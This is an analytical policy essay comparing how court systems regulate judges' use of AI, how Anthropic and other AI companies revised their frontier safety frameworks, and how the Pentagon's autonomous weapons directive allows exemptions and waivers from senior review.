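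The D.C. policy's ban on delegation may be hard to apply. An accompanying guide lets support staff use AI to predict case outcomes and assess the risk that someone will reoffend. The judge still makes the final decision, but a judge who nearly always follows the software's prediction has in practice delegated much of that decision.

The courts of England and Wales, like the US federal courts, rely on guidance. Judges there are personally responsible for material they issue in their own names. They generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, including any use of AI.

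Brazil tracks judges' use of AI more closely than any of these systems. Its National Council of Justice oversees the administration of the courts and can discipline judges. Judges hold a majority of the council's 15 seats, and the rest go to prosecutors, lawyers and two citizens chosen by Congress. Under the council's Resolution 615 of 2025, courts must classify their AI systems by risk, and a national committee supervises the scheme. Judges who use generative AI to help draft a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use so that the court can monitor and audit it.

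| Court system | What judges and staff must do | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Nothing; the guidance suggests verifying output and considering disclosure | No deadline | Each user |
| California | Each court must ban generative AI or adopt a policy for staff, and for judges' work outside adjudication | December 15, 2025 | Each court, under its own policy |
| New York | Judges and staff must use only approved AI products | October 10, 2025 | The court system approves products; users check output |
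| Washington, D.C. | Users must not delegate decisions to AI and must take training | July 2025 | Users check output; five committees share governance |
| England and Wales | Judges take responsibility for what they issue; the rest is advice | No deadline | Each judge |
| Brazil | Courts must classify AI systems and record judges' use of generative AI in drafting | 2025 | Each court and a national committee |

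Other American states are still building their systems. *From Guardrails to Toolkit* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that Indiana gave its trial courts model policies in February 2026, which judges can use to write their own. In November the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created an 18-member standing committee to develop safeguards and recommend oversight. The committee includes people from outside the judiciary, but the court appoints every member and will receive the committee's reports.

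### How many judges use AI

The best evidence on federal judges comes from a survey in December 2025, four months after the interim guidance. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the courts they studied, and 112 (22.3 percent) responded. Only six of those were appeals court judges, so the results mostly describe trial-level courts.

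About 62 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, and judges used specialised legal tools more often than general ones such as ChatGPT. When the Judicial Conference met three months later, it had not decided whether to enable generative AI in the courts' own research subscriptions, so at least some judges were probably adopting AI faster than the institution.

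The guidance did not produce a common practice among judges. About a third allowed or encouraged people in their chambers to use AI, 20 percent formally prohibited it, 18 percent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24 percent had no official policy. Almost half said that court administrators had not offered them any AI training. There is no similar survey from before July 2025, so it is unclear whether the guidance changed anything.

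The low response rate makes the figure for AI use uncertain. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, or those who use it quietly may have been less willing. If every judge who did not respond had never used AI, the share of sampled judges who had used it would be about 14 percent. Even under that extreme assumption, a fair number of chambers would already be using AI.

By contrast, in a survey of 443 judges and court professionals in state and local courts, 17 percent said their court was using generative AI and 70 percent said their court prohibited AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*. The article gives no response rate. The two surveys also asked different questions, and judges and their staff can use AI even when their court does not officially use it, as Neals found with his intern.

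### Judicial independence

Judges have a good reason to resist supervision of how they work. A supervisor who can inspect a judge's drafts and research can learn how the judge is leaning before a ruling comes out, and one who can also punish the judge for using the wrong method can use that power to punish an unwelcome result. The danger is greatest when the supervisor is a politician or a government agency that often appears in court, but a senior judge could misuse the same power over a junior one. On this view, a judge's use of AI is part of reaching a decision, and nobody outside chambers should police it.

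The usual reply is that judges already work under several kinds of supervision. Losing parties can appeal, and judges usually have to give public reasons, which lawyers and journalists can examine. Federal law also lets anyone file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, and chief judges can start one too. Panels of judges can reprimand a colleague or temporarily stop assigning them new cases.

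The misconduct system protects judges' independence by rejecting complaints that merely attack the merits of a ruling, which are a matter for appeal. A rule about AI could respect the same limit by requiring judges to use approved tools, keep certain records and check every citation, without giving anyone a say in which side should win.

New York and Washington, D.C., already require judges to follow AI rules, and a ban on unapproved software seems unlikely to influence a verdict. California made its standard for adjudication advisory, but it could also have respected judicial independence with mandatory rules.

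### AI use that nobody discloses

Existing checks work best when AI leaves mistakes in the text. An invented quotation is easy to prove, and the losing side's lawyers have a strong reason to look for one. This is how both the Neals and Wingate errors came out. But most uses of AI leave no such trace. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli told a conference that he had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say*, 2026). If a judge did the same without disclosing it, an appeals court reading the transcript would have no reason to suspect it.

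Suppose a judge asks a chatbot to summarise 400 pages of evidence, and the summary leaves out a witness who supports the defendant. Every quotation in the judge's order could still be accurate. The defendant can argue on appeal that the judge ignored the witness, but the appeals court may assume that the judge read the testimony and found it unconvincing. The court would probably view the omission differently if it knew that the judge had read only the summary.

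Misconduct complaints have the same weakness, because people cannot complain about something they do not know happened. Published reasons let readers judge whether an argument holds up, but a chatbot can supply both the conclusion and a plausible argument for it. In such a case, neither an appeals court nor the public could tell whether the judge had followed the interim guidance, which cautions against delegating decisions to AI.

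If chatbots stop inventing cases, orders will contain fewer errors, which benefits the parties. But the remaining problems, such as a slanted summary or a judge who accepts whatever the tool proposes, could become harder to detect because there will be no fake citations to reveal them.

If an order is correct and its reasons are sound, it may not matter whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote the first draft. Judges have long relied on law clerks for research and drafts without telling the parties, and appeals courts review the order without asking who wrote it.

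Comparing an AI tool to a law clerk is fair for routine drafting, but the comparison is weaker when the tool adds information or influences the outcome. A judge hires and trains a clerk and can question the clerk about a draft, but usually knows little about how a commercial AI model produced its answer. Dixon and colleagues warn that judges who get information or analysis from AI may rely on material that the parties have had no chance to rebut. This concern applies even when the information is true, because the parties might have shown that it was irrelevant or incomplete.

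Disclosing AI use in every order would solve part of the problem, but it has drawbacks. Losing parties might challenge sound rulings just because a judge used AI to fix the grammar, and judges might avoid useful tools to prevent such challenges. Disclosure also depends on judges being honest and knowing whether their clerks and interns used AI. If Neals did not know about the use of ChatGPT, he could not have disclosed it on June 30.

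An automatic record like the one Brazil requires is a better compromise. The court could keep it confidential and open it only for an audit or after a credible complaint, so it would reveal much less about a judge's thinking than routine inspection would. It would miss a clerk who used a private account on a personal phone, and it would need rules about who may open it. But the federal judiciary already accepts logging for security. In March 2026 one of its committees approved policy language requiring courts to follow a standard for logging activity on their computer systems.

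## The power to rewrite the rule: AI companies' safety frameworks

The federal courts gave their judges advice that nobody has to follow. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in 2023 to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. That was unusually firm for a company policy, but Anthropic had kept the power to rewrite it, and in February 2026 it removed the promise.

### How an if-then commitment works

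In an if-then commitment, a company sets a capability threshold, names the safeguard that any model reaching it will require, and promises to pause if the safeguard isn't ready. The company can make this promise without knowing when dangerous models will arrive, because it needs the safeguard only once a model reaches the threshold.

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic organised its thresholds and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing its ability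 to copy itself and survive without human help.

The procedure worked roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic tests a model whenever its effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.
2. The tests give a warning before the model is dangerous, with a target safety margin of six times the effective compute.
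3. If a model triggers the warning and Anthropic has not yet secured its systems against theft to the ASL-3 standard, training stops while staff work out whether the test was too sensitive.
4. If it was, Anthropic writes a better test, amends the policy and resumes training. If the danger is real, training stays paused until the safeguards are in place.

The margin had to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the warning threshold is 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but Anthropic would test it again at 396, before it reached 600.

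In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

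Step 4 already gave Anthropic some discretion by letting it decide whether its own alarm was false. Such discretion is hard to avoid when the tests are new and often wrong.

### The escape clause

Version 1.0 also had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had to consult governments first, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

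In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat its own model as less risky just because other companies had released dangerous ones. It wrote that other language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Version 2.0, from October 2024, accepted much of the reasoning that this footnote had rejected. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under that version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

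The new clause required only a careless competitor, rather than something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, as the old one had. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and few readers seem to have noticed it. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but does not mention the wider escape clause.

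### The removal of the pause commitment

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, on March 31, dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the level below it, but added thresholds above ASL-3. Version 2.2, on May 14, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. It first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month.

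Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public promise not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. It divided the safeguards into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry.

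The difference is clearest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model protect it from theft even by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, study its models' behaviour and publish the results in Risk Reports. For the less advanced chemical and biological threats, it still plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards.

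The table sets some of the old wording beside the new.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (version 1.0) | "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" (version 3.4) |
| Demanding safeguards | "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels" (version 2.2) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (version 3.0) |
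| AI that does AI research | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" (version 2) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (version 3.0) |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and one of the most dangerous.

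Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

### Moving the threshold

Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under version 2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and kept only the much higher threshold in the last row of the table.

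Anthropic then revised the higher threshold twice. The phrase "two years of progress in one" could mean either that researchers were twice as productive or that AI was improving twice as fast. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to satisfy because doubling the research effort does not necessarily double the results.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

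Version 3.4 also settled that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. The pace of progress must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose progress without the tools would have fallen from ninefold a year to threefold, and the tools keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the rate of progress, because two years at threefold would produce the same ninefold improvement, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met because progress is no faster than before.

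This definition is reasonable if the aim is to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, as Anthropic says it is. But it also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was approaching it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new wording took effect.

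However, version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. In a November 2 amendment to the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold and was considering a policy update to preserve human control, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

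Four months after rewriting the threshold, the company declared that it had been met. It would hardly have done so if it had rewritten the threshold only to avoid reaching it. But by then the policy no longer required a pause at the threshold, so the declaration had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy. Silence was also riskier, because a company that misleads investors can be sued.

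### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can use this argument, pointing out that the other four already account for 8 points and that its own share is small. If all five reason this way, the total risk is 10 points, though none thinks its own decision made much difference.

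Anthropic would reply that its presence also makes the other companies safer. If its research and example cut their combined risk from 8 points to 5, adding Anthropic's own 2 points brings the total to 7, still below the 8 without it. The dispute depends largely on whether that 3-point reduction is real. The reduction is very hard to measure, and the company that estimates it stands to lose a great deal of business if it isn't real.

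The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as another justification for the change. The November declaration fits this explanation well, since Anthropic acknowledged meeting its highest AI research threshold once it no longer risked having to stop work as a result.

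Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and those results were not enough to show that the models were dangerous. More thorough studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for higher levels on its own. The research organisation RAND found that meeting its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

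The company could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it chose not to because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because a policy with the same main promise but much weaker requirements would have attracted less criticism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it in more general terms. He argues that companies do not yet know enough to choose binding commitments well, and that Anthropic came to regret some of those it chose. He also argues that "overreaching" can have serious downsides without strong political support for slowing AI down. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and even critics of the change accept that he had always described them as weaker than many of his colleagues did.

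His point about knowledge is a good argument for letting a company revise its thresholds and safeguards, but a weaker one for removing the pause. A company can be unsure which test shows that a model is dangerous and still promise to pause if its best current test indicates danger.

### The objections

The most serious objection is that other people relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi collected statements by Anthropic employees who had presented the commitment as firm. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted the bold sentence from version 1.0 and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound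 the company.

This matters because Anthropic benefited from the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that the company and its staff used it to dismiss criticism, to recruit people worried about AI and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Any lawmaker who held back in 2023 because of the promise has lost the chance to regulate at that time.

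Anthropic had always described the policy as a document that would change, and Hubinger says he was explaining where the limits were, not saying they would never move. But in version 1.0 the company wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, concedes that the early text and many employees' statements gave a "much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new version does. He thinks giving that impression showed poor judgement.

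Anthropic's policy affected its behaviour while compliance was affordable, so the record only partly supports the objection that a rule its author drops when it becomes expensive was never a constraint. Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed them to meet its ASL-3 standard, and it says the policy forced it to do this work. But it describes the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and it removed the pause before facing the higher levels, where safeguards would be much more expensive. The earlier comparison of costs would predict this from an institution that can easily amend its own rule.

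Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the company kept all its existing safeguards. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep its promise to pause and use the escape clause, or openly drop the promise and offer something else. They prefer the last option. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

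Their three options leave out a more modest promise. Anthropic could have committed to a pause of fixed length, say two months, whenever a model crossed a threshold without the recommended safeguards. It would have lost some ground to competitors, but governments and the public would have had time to react. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, such as setting a minimum budget for safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing the most capable models.

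On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models after all, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the company's own steps under the heading "Voluntary Actions".

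The announcement weakens the prediction that Anthropic would never pause unless a rule required it. In April, thezvi promised to admit being wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A few days is too short to tell whether this pause will meet that test. It also covers only releases, while the 2023 commitment covered training too. Unless one of the two remaining situations for delay applied, the policy did not require this pause, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

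### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy influenced much of the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had such a framework by early 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves ways to respond to careless competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

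Google DeepMind reserved more freedom for itself. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these because it sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor both start with safeguards that score 8 out of 10. If the competitor drops to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Its duty not to raise the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would rise.

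Conversely, Anthropic promises in its current policy to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

All three companies can also amend their frameworks without an outsider's consent. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and advises the company's leadership on them. Google DeepMind wrote that it might change its approach as it gained experience. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust.

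### Telling learning from retreat

A safety policy for a technology that changes every few months has to change too, so an amendment is not in itself a sign of bad faith. These questions help to tell whether an institution has learned something or is avoiding a cost:

- Did it make the change well before the rule was about to apply?
- Did it give outsiders notice, with time to object?
- Did anyone with no stake in the outcome have to approve?
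- Did it publish a redline, which is a copy that marks every deletion and addition?
- Did it add anything in exchange, and was that worth as much as what it removed?

The table applies four of them to three of Anthropic's revisions. It omits approval because none of the three required an outsider's consent.

| Test | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
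|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Seven months before ASL-3 safeguards took effect | The month ASL-3 safeguards took effect | Two weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty ruling out a threshold |
| Notice | Detailed changelog, but silent on the wider escape clause | Changelog with specific reasons | Long explanation on the day it took effect |
| Redline | None listed | Yes | None listed |
| Added in exchange | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Nothing | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap and outside review in some cases |

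One change in version 2.0 looks like genuine learning. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. That reason is specific and would make sense even for a company that didn't want to move faster. The changelog contains no such explanation for the wider escape clause in the same version.

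The timing of version 2.2 counts against Anthropic, which narrowed a security standard just before it was due to apply. But the change was small, and Anthropic published a redline and its reasons, so critics could see exactly what the company had removed and judge whether it was right about insiders.

The timing of version 3.0 can be read in two ways. Anthropic did act before reaching the higher safety levels, as it says, and announcing the change then was more honest than waiting for a model that would have forced a pause. But Thomas recalls that staff were discussing a policy of this kind as early as January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the old commitment in its opening sentence, and outsiders continued to rely on a promise that the company's staff knew might not last.

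Anthropic's rules for announcing changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) are weak. The company can publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect, so critics may have no chance to object first. New York's police, by contrast, published a draft of their facial recognition policy and corrected it after public comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on recent changes to the RSP, which helps readers keep track of them, but only after they have taken effect.

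As of May 2026, Anthropic's website listed redlines for four small revisions of its safety framework but for neither of the two major rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a list of every old commitment, marked as kept, weakened or dropped, would also have shown readers what changed. The changelog for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post.

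The measures Anthropic added in exchange are valuable. Its Risk Reports cover some models used only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Its roadmap set a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early.

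But Anthropic chose the goal, set the deadline and judged the result, and the policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments". If the work had been late, the company would have had to report the delay but could have continued to train and release models, whereas the 2023 policy required it to stop if a safeguard was missing.

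## Exemptions and waivers: the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive

Anthropic rewrote its policy to escape a burdensome promise. The Pentagon has had less need to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, because the directive already provides two ways around its most demanding step, the senior review. In that review, top officials must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. An exemption excludes a class of weapons from the review, and a waiver suspends the review for a particular weapon that would otherwise require it.

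### What the directive covers

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided or manually guided munitions, and systems that are not weapons. Other autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing and let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get new input from an operator.

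Four kinds of weapon have to meet these standards but are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the department does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects
- weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
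- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine

The exemptions for defensive weapons are easy to justify because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. The US Navy has relied for decades on automated defences such as the Phalanx gun. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more, because it covers many ordinary guided missiles and depends on what the department intends a weapon to do.

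According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work. The first approval comes before "formal development", which for most weapons starts only after a preliminary design review. By then a weapon may already have a design, a contractor and supporters in one of the armed services.

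### An imagined drone

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to an area of 100 square kilometres, searches for mobile rocket launchers and strikes any that it recognises, even if jamming has cut its radio link. It would go through the directive as follows:

1. The Army checks whether the directive applies. The drone is armed and steers itself, so it does.
2. The Army classifies the drone. An operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but not a particular launcher or group of launchers. The drone is therefore autonomous.
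3. The Army checks the exemptions. The drone attacks instead of defending and uses explosives, so none applies.
4. Before formal development, the Army needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic tests, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
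5. The Army builds and tests the drone.
6. Before fielding, the Army needs a second set of approvals, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials now look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown, for instance, that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
7. If the Army later makes a substantial change to the drone's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it has to start the senior review again.

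All three officials must approve at each stage, so any of them can stop the drone. But fairly small changes to the plan would take it out of the review:

| How the Army plans to use the drone | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks an area and a type of launcher, and the drone finds and strikes its own targets | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| An operator must approve each launcher over a video link, and the drone has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
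| An operator picks one particular group of launchers, and the drone finds and strikes that group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone protects a staffed base from incoming rockets, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised defence | No |

The third version depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks and rules out a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones may then hunt for each tank separately, they are doing much the same thing as the autonomous version in the table, based on an operator's single decision about a formation that no longer exists.

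The second version could use the same drone and software as the first. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in a way that needs approval unless they have that approval. This is a real restriction, but it depends on commanders obeying it, and a commander who loses the video link to jamming in the middle of a battle would be tempted to ignore it.

The department must document its reasons for treating a weapon as exempt. But the directive does not require the three senior officials to confirm that decision, and its working group on autonomous weapons advises on classification only when a military service or agency asks.

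### The waiver

The directive covers waivers in a single sentence. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to review the weapon later.

Under a waiver, the armed service that owns the weapon must still test it, train its operators and have lawyers review it. But it no longer has to convince three senior officials from outside the service that it has done these things well.

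There are good reasons to allow waivers. If enemy jamming has grounded the drones that protect a unit, a three-month review could lead to more deaths than a faulty weapon would. But urgent need is most likely to arise in wartime, when services are also most likely to rush their tests and a mistake is most likely to kill someone. Giving each waiver a fixed expiry date, with a full review before any renewal, would have kept most of the benefit.

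A Deputy Secretary who grants a waiver can also be blamed if the weapon hits the wrong target. An exemption requires only a documented judgement that the weapon belongs in an exempt class, so an official who wants to avoid the review has reason to look for an exemption before asking for a waiver.

### What human judgment requires

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" means people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. They must also have the training to understand what the weapon can do. The phrase does not require a person to approve each target or control the weapon manually.

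A commander who sends the launcher-hunting drone into an empty stretch of desert after checking for civilians would probably satisfy the standard, while one who sends it into a city without checking probably would not. In both cases, no one approves the specific launcher that the drone strikes.

Pentagon officials have sometimes described a stricter rule than the one they have. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A human "in the loop" usually means someone who selects or approves targets, but the directive includes a process for approving weapons that work without such a person.

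The government has defended the vague wording as deliberate. A 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and kind of warfare. A rule that suits a drone over a city would indeed make a ship's missile defences useless. But the department could have written different rules for different settings, as it did with its exemptions.

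Vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove, because the department decides both what level of judgment is appropriate and whether it met that level. "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems," one critic told Small Wars Journal (2026), discussing the White House's failure to specify who would oversee military AI.

### The review's record

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a department spokesperson said that the directive had not yet "required" any weapon to go through the senior review. The department has since disclosed less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through the updated review. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons and did not explicitly say why. In August 2023, one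 senior expert said that the process had started but that the details were classified.

The spokesperson's 2019 statement could mean that no weapon qualified for the review, or that some did and the Deputy Secretary waived it. The wording fits both explanations because a waiver removes the requirement.

The first explanation is more likely, at least for the years up to 2019. The best-known American automated weapons were defensive and therefore exempt, and most guided missiles count as semi-autonomous. Even with the Altius drone, the operator reportedly decides whether to strike. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the US military has authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied authorising one.

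The review may still have had an effect before 2019. A service might have kept an operator in charge of a weapon partly to avoid two rounds of senior approval, so the review could have encouraged human control without ever taking place. Or the services may have wanted an operator in charge anyway because the software was not good enough. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and after 2023 it does not even show whether the review has approved or rejected anything.

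### Notices to Congress

Congress has responded to this silence mainly by requiring reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and the reasons for it. The following year's act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

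In December 2025, the U.S. Congress filled a gap in these duties by passing a law that requires the Pentagon to give notice of waivers. Each notice must state the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and include the waiver's expected duration. The law also covers any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renumbering the directive.

The requirement to notify Congress makes secret waivers harder to defend, but the committees cannot block a waiver. They may not learn of it until 30 days after the Deputy Secretary signs it, when the weapon could already be in use. The law also requires no notice when the department decides that a weapon is exempt. Officials could classify a drone as semi-autonomous when an outsider would call it autonomous, and they would not need a waiver or have to tell Congress.

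### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump's order of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. As of early December, there is no public record of a new version, so it is unclear whether the exemptions, the waiver or the senior review will remain. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it.

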